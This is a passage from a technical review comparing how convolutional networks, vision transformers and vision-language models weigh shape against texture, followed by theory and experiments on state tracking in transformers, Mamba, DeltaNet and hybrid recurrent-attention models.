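| + larger crops | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + more frequent augmentation | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| + longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The number of shape answers more than tripled, so the rise in the score is not a side effect of how it treats other mistakes. Cropping matters because standard training uses random crops that may cover as little as 8 percent of a picture, which can keep an animal's fur but lose its outline. The last three changes also lowered ImageNet accuracy by several points, which suggests that texture helps with that task.

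The training objective and the architecture had smaller effects. Across five objectives, the shape bias of a ResNet-50 ranged from 14.4 to 37.0 percent. The highest figure came from SimCLR, which trains a network to represent altered versions of the same picture similarly. But an ordinary classifier trained with SimCLR's augmentation reached 40.4 percent, so the augmentation probably explains SimCLR's lead. Under the usual objective, switching from AlexNet to ResNet-50 lowered the shape bias from 29.8 to 21.9 percent.

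Networks that classify images by texture still represent shape. Hermann and colleagues froze a standard ResNet-50 and trained linear classifiers on the output of its last convolutional layer. On the cue-conflict images, these classifiers identified the shape 66 percent of the time and the texture 81 percent, where chance was 6 percent. In AlexNet, shape was easier to recover than texture (78 percent against 66). The preference for texture thus arises partly in the layers that turn this information into a decision, so a similarity score of the representations might not reflect it.

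### Comparisons with vision transformers

In 2021 several groups gave the cue-conflict test to vision transformers. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli et al., 2021) compared four transformers with a ResNet-50 trained on the same two image datasets. The transformers had a higher shape bias, but they were also at least three times as large as the ResNet, so the comparison controlled for training data but not for model size. Further training on augmented images raised shape bias in both the ResNet and the smallest transformer.

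They also found a sign that shape bias captures only part of the resemblance between a network's vision and a person's. The ResNet was closer than the transformers to people in which categories it confused with each other. Most of those mistakes match neither the image's shape nor its texture, so the shape-bias score excludes them.

*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) instead matched models by size, comparing DeiT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million weights, with a ResNet-50 of 23 million. Again, the transformer was more shape-biased. But DeiT models normally train with heavy augmentation, which can raise shape bias by itself, as the ResNet-50 results above show. When Naseer and colleagues trained DeiT-S on the repainted ImageNet without augmentation, its shape bias reached 93 percent, compared with 81 percent for the ResNet-50 trained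 on repainted images. This higher shape bias came with lower accuracy on normal photographs, 52.5 percent compared with the ResNet's 60.

A vision transformer's patch size also affects the result. Both *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) and *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts* (2021) report more correct shape answers with patches 32 pixels wide than with patches 16 pixels wide. *FlexiViT* (2022) describes a transformer that can work with many patch sizes, and its shape bias rose with larger patches. As in the worked example's ratio effect, the rise came mainly from the model recognizing fewer textures, and less from it recognizing more shapes.

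Transformers also seemed to benefit more from scale. *Delving Deep* reports that larger transformers had a stronger shape bias, whereas *Understanding Robustness* found that shape accuracy did not track model size among ResNets trained on 300 million images. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87 percent for a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, trained on about 4 billion images and fine-tuned on ImageNet. This was a record at the time and not far below the human figure of 96 percent. The result shows that a transformer can reach a high shape bias with enough size and data, but there was no convolutional network of the same size, trained on the same images, for comparison.

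### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argued that the cue-conflict images had misled the field from the start. They raised three objections:

- The texture images carry more than texture. They also contain colour and pieces of outline, so an answer that counts as texture may rest on a fragment of shape.
- The repainting covers the background as well as the object. A network that adds up local evidence from the whole image therefore gets much more evidence for the texture's category than for the shape's.
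- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

A control experiment from the original study gives the second objection some support. Geirhos and colleagues also made images in which the texture filled only the object's silhouette and the background was white. On these images, the convolutional networks' texture bias was weaker, although people still favoured shape.

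Burgert and colleagues also objected to forcing networks to choose between conflicting cues. A network may follow the more conspicuous cue, which need not be the one it relies on in normal images. They therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also disrupted local shape, because it broke up the parts of the object. To remove texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, and to remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

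The test set had 800 ImageNet pictures, 50 from each of the 16 categories. Most were chosen because a ResNet-50 classified them with the greatest confidence. Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any picture. They chose from an alphabetical list of category names instead of icons and could also answer "not clear". The table shows accuracy after each change as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

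| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 | |
| *Convolutional networks* | | | | | |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 | 25.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 | 25.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 94 | 61 | 91 | 96 | 28.6 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 | 28.6 |
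| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 | 30.0 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 93 | 42 | 90 | 96 | 24.0 |
| MobileNetV3 | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 | 5.4 |
| ConvMixer | 92 | 44 | 82 | 89 | 21.1 |
| *Transformers* | | | | | |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 | 86.6 |
| DeiT | 94 | 73 | 93 | 97 | 86.6 |
| Swin | 92 | 71 | 91 | 94 | 87.8 |
| CLIP ViT | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 | 86.6 |

The two ResNet-50 rows share an architecture, but modern training raised the accuracy retained without local shape from 28 to 62 percent, close to the 64 percent of a vision transformer more than three times as large. Burgert and colleagues suggest that stronger regularization, better augmentation and longer training explain the gain. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with their captions, retained 76 percent, the same as people. Its encoder has as many weights as the vision transformer, so its 12-point advantage probably comes from its training.

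Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The claim about local shape depends on how strongly each image change suppressed its cue. In their measurements, a smoothing filter almost identical to the one in the experiment left about 52 percent of an image's texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18 percent of its shape. A network that relied equally on both cues would therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle.

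A high score on shuffled images is not evidence of a stronger preference for shape. The pieces keep their texture, so a classifier that used only texture would retain most of its accuracy. The standard ResNet-50's fall to 28 percent is good evidence that it needed more than texture, but the modern ResNet-50's 62 percent shows only that it copes better when local shape is broken. Training may have prepared it for this kind of damage. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling resembles some common augmentations, such as blanking out a rectangle of the picture.

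Several convolutional networks lost more than half their accuracy without local shape, despite modern training. EfficientNet retained 24 percent, MobileNetV3 22, EfficientNetV2 42 and ConvMixer 44. Burgert and colleagues suggest that architecture or capacity may still contribute. MobileNetV3 is small, but EfficientNet has more weights than ResNet-50, so a shortage of weights can't explain its score. DeiT and Swin also scored 7 to 12 points higher than the two ConvNeXt models, but they have three times as many weights. Most of these networks were ready-made, each with its own training recipe, so the effects of design and training can be separated in the table only for ResNet-50.

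The same architecture can learn to rely on different features when trained on different kinds of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with the same basic augmentation on everyday photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite pictures. The networks trained on everyday photographs lost the most accuracy when shape was disrupted. Those trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite pictures depended more on texture, which suits categories such as fields and residential areas.

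### The same pieces in a new arrangement

Shape bias and the shuffling test both measure a network's use of shape indirectly. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that a network can pass only by using the arrangement of the parts. An image generator makes 16 square pieces that form one object, such as a wolf, in one order and a different object, such as an elephant, in another. Both pictures contain the same pieces, so a network cannot tell them apart by colour or local texture.

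A network's configural shape score is the share of pairs in which it identifies both objects correctly. With nine categories, guessing would give 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2 percent. Recognizing fewer textures can raise a network's shape bias but not its configural shape score.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. The best were vision transformers trained without category labels: the DINOv2 models, trained on images alone, and SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, trained on images with text. Some came close to human performance. Training made a large difference even between two transformers of the same basic design, ViT-B/16. The one trained with labels scored 23.6 percent and the SigLIP version scored 77.8 percent, although their ImageNet accuracies were almost equal (76.4 and 75.0 percent). An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.7 percent, not far below the transformer trained with labels.

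Three methods each increased shape bias but barely changed the test's configural score: training on repainted images, training on images altered to fool the network, and silencing all but the most active units. A network can therefore learn to disregard texture without learning how the parts of an object fit together.

Doshi and colleagues then looked for the mechanism in a DINOv2 model. During the test, they restricted attention in one part of the network so that each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps. In the middle layers, this sharply reduced the configural score. Allowing attention only to more distant patches had little effect. The transformer trained with labels depended less on distant patches. Attention allows every vision transformer to compare distant parts of an image, but training seems to determine how much the model does so.

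The reported scores are all multiples of 1/72, which suggests that the test has only 72 pairs. If so, each pair is worth 1.4 points, which is precise enough to detect a gap of 54 points but not to rank models that score almost the same. The pairs also come from a single image generator and a single style of painting.

### Changing the cue with words

Vision-language models attach an image encoder to a language model, so users can ask about a picture in ordinary words. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) used this in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* to test whether the preferred cue is fixed once training ends. They showed models the cue-conflict images and asked which of the 16 categories best described each one. With this neutral question, the models' shape biases ranged from about 53 to 74 percent.

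They then changed only the wording of the prompt, for example by asking the model to identify the primary shape in the image. They also had another language model repeatedly write new prompts, using the shape bias and accuracy from earlier attempts as feedback. Prompts alone could lower shape bias to 49 percent or raise it to 72 percent with little change in accuracy. Accuracy matters because a model could reach a perfect shape bias by mislabelling every image it would otherwise have classified by texture. Steering towards texture often worked better than steering towards shape.

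The image encoder must therefore pass on both cues, and the language model affects which one determines the answer. People seem less flexible about which cue they use. In the original cue-conflict study, Geirhos and colleagues told ten people to ignore shape and click on the texture, but the participants' answers still showed a substantial shape bias.

Gavrikov and colleagues also say that adding language tends to make a model more shape-biased than its encoder. Their paired comparison only weakly supports this. Of 11 models, four differed significantly from their encoders, two towards shape and two towards texture. Several of the models used the same CLIP encoder, and their shape biases ranged from 3.9 points below the encoder's to 4.2 points above it.

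### Shape bias and robustness

Researchers were interested in shape bias partly because they hoped that networks that rely on shape would be more robust to noise, fog and other corruptions. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on repainted pictures was more robust to almost every distortion they tried, but less robust to blur.

Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification*, examined the relation across 43 classifiers. They made two versions of each picture. One smoothed away the texture and kept the main edges, and the other filled irregular cells with random pieces of the picture, which kept texture and destroyed shape. If Qₛ, Qₜ and Qₒ are a network's accuracies on the shape version, the texture version and the original, their robustness score is

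R = (Qₛ + Qₜ) / (2Qₒ).

A network gets a high two-cue score if it can recognize objects from shape alone and from texture alone. Heinert and colleagues compared this score with the accuracy that remained after contrast changes, blurring, noise and other corruptions. The rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree, was 0.95 for the two-cue score and 0.79 for cue-conflict shape bias. So shape bias predicts robustness in classifiers, but the ability to use both cues predicts it better. This pattern did not hold for 23 networks that label every pixel of a scene. On street scenes, a shape-bias score based on the same two versions had a correlation of 0.67 with robustness, compared with 0.47 for the two-cue score.

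Doshi and colleagues likewise found that their configural score correlated more strongly than shape bias with robustness to noise (0.81 versus 0.62). It also correlated much more strongly with whether a network relies on the object or the background (0.76 versus 0.32). All these correlations come from networks that differ in size, data and training as well as in shape bias, so they do not show that making a given network more shape-biased would make it more robust.

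A preference for shape is also not always useful. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared a standard convolutional network with a version whose filters spread over a wider area, a change that earlier work had linked to shape bias. After they retrained only the last layer for each task, the wider version was 3.1 percentage points more accurate on sketches and 2.1 points more accurate on silhouettes. On dog breeds, which often share a body shape and differ in their coats, its accuracy was 45.0 percent, compared with 71.5 percent for the standard network.

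### How much of the difference is architectural

Most of the comparisons above change the training along with the design. Hermann and colleagues came closest to changing the design alone by replacing every convolutional layer in a ResNet-50 with an attention layer and keeping the training settings the same. The shape bias was 23.2 percent with convolution and 20.2 percent with attention, so this change did not increase shape bias. But each of these attention layers covered only a 7-by-7 neighbourhood, while a standard vision transformer can connect opposite corners of an image in its first layer.

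The distance over which a network can combine information matters, at least at the extreme. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 in which each unit sees only a small square of the image. When trained and tested on repainted pictures, ResNet-50 had the right category among its top five answers 79 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a BagNet with 33-pixel squares and 10 percent for one with 9-pixel squares. On normal photographs, the 9-pixel version reached 70 percent. Training cannot overcome this limit, because a BagNet cannot relate distant parts of an object. An ordinary ResNet-50 can, so the limit does not explain why it prefers texture after standard training.

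The best evidence for an architectural difference in ordinary networks comes from two CLIP models that Heinert and colleagues tested. OpenAI trained both on the same captioned images with the same objective, but one encodes images with a vision transformer and the other with a ResNet-101. On the cue-conflict images, shape bias was 56.4 percent for the vision transformer and 24.6 percent for the ResNet-101.

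| CLIP image encoder | Original pictures | Texture smoothed away | Shape destroyed | Cue-conflict shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/32) | 97.2% | 79.9% | 75.8% | 56.4% |
| Convolutional network (ResNet-101) | 96.7% | 60.5% | 77.6% | 24.6% |

The two models do about equally well on the original pictures and on texture alone. The transformer does much better when it has to rely on shape, so its higher shape bias is not just a result of recognizing fewer textures. Gavrikov and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same pattern: CLIP training raised the shape bias of transformers but not of convolutional networks. The two encoders differ in size, and a single pair is limited evidence for a general claim. Still, a 32-point gap is hard to attribute to training alone when both models had the same data and objective.

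Training probably accounts for most of the gap in shape bias that Geirhos and colleagues found between convolutional networks and people. Augmentation and longer training raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from about 20 to 62 percent, and training on repainted pictures raised it to 81 percent, so convolution does not lock a network into preferring texture. Architecture seems to affect how much a network learns about shape from the same examples, by about 3 points in the ImageNet comparison and 32 in the CLIP one. A plausible reason for the contrast is that the CLIP transformer had long-range attention and the modified ResNet-50 did not, but nobody has tested this with everything else held fixed. Both comparisons used networks far smaller than the 22-billion-parameter transformer, so it is unknown whether a convolutional network trained at that scale would fall behind or catch up.

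## State tracking in transformers and recurrent models

Convolutional networks and vision transformers can both learn to classify by shape or by texture, so architecture affects only which cue they tend to use. Language architectures can differ more sharply, because there may be no setting of an architecture's weights that solves a given task. Much of the research on these limits on expressive power concerns state tracking, which means working out the current state of something from its starting state and a sequence of updates.

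### Light switches and shell games

State tracking means computing uₙ(… u₂(u₁(x)) …), where x is the start state and the functions u₁, u₂, …, uₙ are the updates. The simplest example is parity. If a light is initially off, and each 1 in the input flips its switch while each 0 leaves it alone, the light is on at the end if the number of 1s is odd. A harder example is the shell game, in which five objects sit in a row, someone repeatedly swaps two of them, and the player has to say where a particular object ended up.

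The order of the updates matters in the shell game but not for parity. Suppose balls A to E lie in positions 1 to 5. Swapping positions 1 and 3 and then positions 3 and 5 gives C B E D A, while the same swaps in the opposite order give E B A D C. Ball A ends up in position 5 in the first case and position 3 in the second.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, show that several practical tasks include the shell game as a special case. A program can swap the values of five variables, and characters in a story can trade coins. For chess, they describe a board on which a fixed series of twelve moves swaps two pieces and leaves the rest in place. Any system that can follow every series of chess moves could therefore play the shell game. This holds when each move is written only as a start square and an end square. Standard notation also names the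 piece, which may make tracking easier.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

An LSTM can track the cups in a shell game by keeping the current arrangement in its state and applying one swap per step. A transformer reads all the swaps at once and exchanges information between positions once per layer, so a 32-layer model has 32 rounds of exchange whether there are 50 swaps or 50,000. Once the swaps outnumber the layers, it has to handle more than one swap in a single round.

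This is easy for parity, because counting the 1s takes one parallel step. The shell game with three objects also reduces to counting. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) explains that one only needs to know whether the number of swaps is odd and keep a second count modulo 3. Five is the smallest number of objects for which the problem cannot be reduced to such counts.

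To state the resulting limit exactly, theorists compare neural networks with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates without loops, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. Two classes of problem matter here:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, however long the input. The number of gates may grow with the input, but no faster than some fixed power of its length. Each gate can check whether at least k of its inputs are 1. With enough processors, a computer could solve such a problem in a fixed number of steps.
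- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length and each gate has at most two inputs. Each doubling of the input then adds only a constant amount of depth.

Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most theorists believe NC¹ is larger, but no one has proved it. The five-object shell game is NC¹-complete, which means every problem in NC¹ can be translated into it. If a constant-depth circuit could solve the shell game, such circuits could solve every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same.

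Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof assumes that a transformer reading n tokens stores each number with about log n bits, enough to point to any position in the input but not to pack the whole input into one number. A shallow circuit can carry out each layer's operations, such as sums, in parallel, and stacking a fixed number of these circuits keeps the depth constant. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than computers use in practice.

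It follows that no transformer can play the five-object shell game perfectly, but only under three conditions:

- TC⁰ and NC¹ are different.
- The number of swaps grows without bound while the number of layers stays fixed.
- The model answers in a single pass, without writing out intermediate steps and reading them back.

The result also concerns exact solutions, so a transformer could still be right most of the time. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any architecture as easy to run in parallel will have similar limits. They add that the limits might help by steering training towards useful solutions, but they have no evidence for this.

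The theorem does not specify how long a sequence must be before the limit matters. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a transformer can solve any tracking problem with finitely many states if its depth grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. The paper's construction handles up to 107 steps with 32 layers and about 440,000 with 80, so every four extra layers double the length. A better construction might handle longer sequences at the same depth. Extra width helps much less, because without extra depth the width would have to grow faster than any fixed power of the length. A deep model may therefore be expressive enough for sequences of ordinary length, but it still has to learn one of these solutions in training.

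### The shortcuts that transformers learn

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash et al., 2022) defines a shortcut as a solution whose depth grows more slowly than the number of updates. The general method is to combine updates before applying them to a state. Given eight swaps, one round combines neighbouring swaps into four rearrangements, a second combines those into two, and a third combines those into one. For 100 swaps, the method takes seven rounds. A recurrent model would instead pass through every intermediate arrangement.

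Liu and colleagues proved that shortcuts of logarithmic depth exist for every problem with finitely many states. Some problems have shortcuts of constant depth. One layer is enough for parity, because attention can add up the bits and the feedforward network can then compute whether the total is odd. Two layers are enough to track a walker who moves left and right along a corridor with a wall at each end, however long the corridor or the walk. More generally, constant-depth shortcuts exist for any problem that breaks down into counters and simple memory units. For the five-object shell game, they exist only if TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same.

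Shallow transformers learned such shortcuts through ordinary training on a wide variety of problems. But they were inaccurate on unfamiliar kinds of sequences, including longer ones, and did worse than recurrent models when training provided less information about the correct states.

Li and colleagues looked for these shortcuts inside language models. They trained Pythia and GPT-2 models, both transformers, on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, with the correct arrangement supplied after every step. They then used two methods to find out how the models arrived at their answers:

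- In probing, they trained a linear classifier to read the current arrangement from the internal vectors at each layer.
- In patching, they altered the first rearrangement, restored the original signals for part of the sequence at one layer, and checked whether the original answer came back.

The number of steps the probe could read grew roughly exponentially with depth, as expected if the model combines updates in pairs. If the model applied one update per layer, that number would grow by the same small amount at each layer. Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step simulation. Seven rounds of pairwise combination fit easily into the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, the study's main model.

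Some models combined complete rearrangements in pairs. Others first computed whether the overall rearrangement was even or odd, meaning whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to produce. For five objects, this narrows the 120 possible arrangements to 60, and these models then used pairwise combination to choose among them. Some of their early-layer attention heads focused on the odd rearrangements in the sequence. The overall rearrangement is odd if the sequence contains an odd number of these, and even otherwise.

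Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to roughly the training length and then failed abruptly. The kind that combined complete rearrangements usually stayed accurate on longer sequences. The other kind still got the even-or-odd answer right at lengths where it got the full answer wrong.

All the models were transformers, so being a transformer does not explain which method a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods. Pythia models that had already trained on ordinary text tended to combine complete rearrangements, while those that had not tended to start with the even-or-odd step. Sometimes changing the order of the training examples switched the method. Li and colleagues could also produce the even-or-odd method by training models on parity first. Their experiments do not show whether models use the same methods to follow events in ordinary text.

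### State that moves up the layers

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes a consequence of fixed depth that could affect even short texts. Within a single pass, signals in a transformer only move upwards through the layers. If the model computes a state in layer 6, any new state that depends on it has to appear in layer 7 or higher. Each dependent update pushes the state further up until the model runs out of layers. Layers 1 to 5 cannot use the layer 6 state at any later position in the text.

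In their example, Fred takes a day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash first gave advice about footwear for a river bank. When the user then asked whether Fred would find an ATM at this bank, it replied that this was highly likely. Mozer and colleagues explain the reversal with earlier work on Gemma2-9B, in which the word "bank" was ambiguous in the shallow layers and was resolved to a river bank only in deeper layers. When the model processes the ATM question, its shallow layers have access only to the ambiguous representation, and they may connect "bank" with "ATM" before the correct meaning is available.

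The mechanism is plausible, but individual conversations are weak evidence that it causes such mistakes. Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that newer models make this one much less often. In another of their examples, a guessing game, Gemini 3 Thinking wrote down 42 as its secret number in its reasoning but still answered "lower" when the player guessed 42. Limited depth does not explain this error, because the number was already in the text and even the first layer could have used it.

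Transformers do so well despite this restriction because they can attend to their whole input, which often turns state tracking into a search for the relevant sentence. They can also track things separately when they don't depend on each other, such as the locations of two characters. State tracking is hardest when each update in a long chain depends on the one before and there is no shortcut.

### Why Mamba shares the limit

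Merrill and colleagues proved that Mamba cannot play the shell game as an LSTM does, even though both are recurrent models that pass their state along the sequence. As with transformers, the result assumes a single pass through a fixed number of layers, sequences of unbounded length, and that TC⁰ differs from NC¹.

The reason lies in the linear update. Write it as hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, where the matrix Aₜ may change from step to step. Starting from a state of zero, three steps give

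h₃ = A₃A₂B₁x₁ + A₃B₂x₂ + B₃x₃.

The product of the A matrices determines how an early input changes on its way to the final state, so the difficulty of the whole computation depends on how hard these products are to compute. In S4, an early state-space model, A is always the same, so the products are powers of one matrix. In Mamba, A changes with the input but is diagonal, so it multiplies each number in the state by a separate factor. Diagonal matrices give the same product in any order. Constant-depth circuits can compute both kinds of product, which puts S4 and Mamba in TC⁰ with the transformer.

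Making A a full matrix that depends on the input removes the limit. The order of multiplication then matters, as it does for swaps. Merrill and colleagues proved that a single such layer can solve any tracking problem with finitely many states. The state vector has a 1 in the slot for the current state and 0 everywhere else, and each input selects a matrix that moves the 1 to the correct new slot. Training can still run in parallel, although the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the length. A nonlinear function inside each update also removes the limit, but it makes parallel training much harder. *M²RNN* (2026) uses a nonlinear update and cites the shell game as a reason.

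Merrill and colleagues tested these predictions on three problems, each with 60 possible states. The first was the shell game restricted to even rearrangements of five objects, which is still NC¹-complete. In the second, order matters, but a constant-depth circuit can solve the problem. The third was addition modulo 60, where order does not matter. For each sequence length, they looked for the smallest number of layers that gave more than 90 percent accuracy.

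A nonlinear recurrent network and a version of S4 with full, input-dependent matrices needed only one layer at every sequence length. In both problems where order mattered, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. The theorem explains this for the shell game but not for the other problem, which is in TC⁰. Either these architectures can compute less than the theorem allows, or training fails to find the constant-depth solution. Transformers needed at least as many layers as S4 and Mamba, and often more, so simple recurrence gave some practical advantage despite the shared limit.

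### Averaging and swapping

Mamba also fails at parity, for a different reason. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, trace the failure to the sign of the numbers in A. Consider a state that is a single number h, starts at 0 and becomes ah + 1 whenever the input is 1:

- If a = −1, the state runs 1, 0, 1, 0, which is exactly the parity.
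- If a = 0.5, it runs 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approaches 2. After enough steps, rounding makes successive states identical, so the model can no longer tell odd from even.
- If a = 1, it counts 1, 2, 3, 4. The count needs more and more bits, and the rest of the network has to tell odd from even for ever larger numbers.

Mamba restricts these factors to between 0 and 1. Grazzi and colleagues proved that a linear recurrent model with fixed precision and a fixed number of layers cannot solve parity at every length if all the eigenvalues of its A matrices are real and non-negative. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that stays on the same line, and a negative eigenvalue reverses the vector's direction. In a diagonal matrix, the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries. To allow negative eigenvalues, Grazzi and colleagues widened the range from between 0 and 1 to between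 −1 and 1, which requires no extra computation.

A diagonal matrix cannot move a number from one slot to another, so allowing negative values is not enough for the shell game. DeltaNet, another linear recurrent model, uses the update I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and the input determines the number β and the unit vector k. The original DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1, while the wider range allows values up to 2.

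To see the effect of this change in the smallest case, let k = (1, −1)/√2. Then kkᵀ has diagonal entries ½ and off-diagonal entries −½.

| | Entries of the matrix | Result for the state (6, 2) | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| I − kkᵀ | ½ everywhere | (4, 4) | 1 and 0 |
| I − 2kkᵀ | 0 on the diagonal, 1 elsewhere | (2, 6) | 1 and −1 |

Both matrices preserve the sum of the two numbers. I − kkᵀ erases their difference by replacing both with their average, so no later step can recover which was larger. I − 2kkᵀ reverses the sign of the difference, which swaps the numbers, and applying it again restores the original order.

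To swap two of five objects, k must have 1/√2 and −1/√2 in their positions and 0 in the other three. A single DeltaNet layer can therefore make one swap per step. Rearranging five objects can take up to four swaps, so the model needs either a product of four swap matrices per step or an input that spreads the rearrangement over several steps.

Grazzi and colleagues trained models on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on 40 to 256. The table gives the best of three runs, scaled so that 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The sLSTM is a nonlinear recurrent model related to the LSTM.

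| Model | Range of eigenvalues | Parity | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| sLSTM | | 1.00 | 0.79 |

With the wider range, both linear models went from complete failure at parity to perfect scores. Only DeltaNet came close to solving modular arithmetic, which fits another of the paper's theorems, that counting modulo 3 requires matrices that mix the numbers in the state. A one-layer transformer can solve parity, so the TC⁰ limit cannot explain the transformer's failure at it. Training did not produce a solution that worked at the longer lengths.

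Results for the shell game also followed the theory. When each input was a single swap, a one-layer DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned the task fully, while a five-layer version without them worked only slightly beyond the training length. Mamba did poorly even with negative eigenvalues. When each input could be any rearrangement of five objects, no model got whole sequences right even at the training length of 32. Spreading each rearrangement over four inputs let a five-layer DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues handle about 50 rearrangements.

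Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet models with up to 1.3 billion weights. The wider range left the models' overall language-modelling performance about the same and improved predictions of code and mathematical text.

### Combining recurrence with attention

Negative eigenvalues let a linear recurrent model track state, but it still needs attention to look up items that its fixed-size state cannot hold. *Olmo Hybrid*, by Merrill, Li and colleagues, combines tracking and lookup in a task called state-based recall. A program stores a long list of bits, sets five variables to positions in the list, and swaps the variables' values many times. The model must then give the bit at the position that one of the variables now holds.

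They proved that a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet and attention layers can solve this task for any number of bits and swaps, while neither a transformer nor a recurrent model can do so alone. The transformer cannot track the swaps, again assuming a single pass, a fixed number of layers and TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. The recurrent model cannot store the list of n bits because its state holds only about log n bits. This half of the proof does not rely on an unproven conjecture, and it also applies to nonlinear recurrent models.

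The hybrid can solve the task with its layers in either order. If the recurrent layers come first, they track the swaps, and attention then looks up the bit at the final position. If attention comes first, it fetches the five bits that the variables initially point to, and the recurrent layers then swap these bits.

The advantage extends beyond this one task. Merrill, Li and colleagues also studied models given extra blank tokens after the input, which provide more room to compute. With enough blanks, hybrids can solve every problem in NC¹, whereas earlier work had shown that transformers can solve exactly those in TC⁰. One problem in NC¹ is working out whether a nested formula of ANDs and ORs is true. The hybrid's attention layers translate such a problem into a shell game, which its recurrent layers then solve.

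To see what the architectures learn in practice, they trained small four-layer models on short Python-style programs. Training began with 8 updates and increased to 64. The hybrids had three recurrent layers followed by one attention layer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the best run of each model, with and without negative eigenvalues (NE). In state-based recall, the list has as many bits as there are swaps. Guessing would give about 20 percent in state tracking and 50 percent in state-based recall.

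| Task and number of updates | Transformer | Recurrent, with NE | Recurrent, without NE | Hybrid, with NE | Hybrid, without NE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking, 4 | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| State tracking, 16 | 17 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| State tracking, 64 | 20 | 100 | 21 | 100 | 96 |
| State tracking, 128 | 23 | 100 | 22 | 100 | 36 |
| State-based recall, 4 | 82 | 100 | 77 | 100 | 86 |
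| State-based recall, 16 | 74 | 100 | 86 | 100 | 94 |
| State-based recall, 64 | 63 | 78 | 60 | 100 | 61 |
| State-based recall, 128 | 54 | 64 | 57 | 100 | 57 |

Only the hybrid with negative eigenvalues solved both tasks at every length. The recurrent model with negative eigenvalues tracked state perfectly but did worse at state-based recall as the list grew, as the theorem predicts. Without negative eigenvalues, both the recurrent model and the hybrid did little better than guessing at state-based recall with 128 swaps.

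The transformer's results are harder to interpret because it got only 51 percent right after four updates, and a theorem about sequences of unbounded length cannot explain such an early failure. The Pythia model in Li and colleagues' study learned to track 100 rearrangements, but it had more layers (12) and was given the correct state after every step. Part of the gap in the table must therefore come from the transformer's small size and the way it was trained.

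How well a hybrid tracks state also depends on the details of its recurrent update. Merrill, Li and colleagues use negative eigenvalues in their 7-billion-parameter model but note that three large hybrids, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5, do not. These three have many more layers than the four-layer hybrids in the experiment, so they may track longer sequences before they fail, but the experiment is not evidence that they would match a hybrid that can swap.

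## Generalizing to longer sequences

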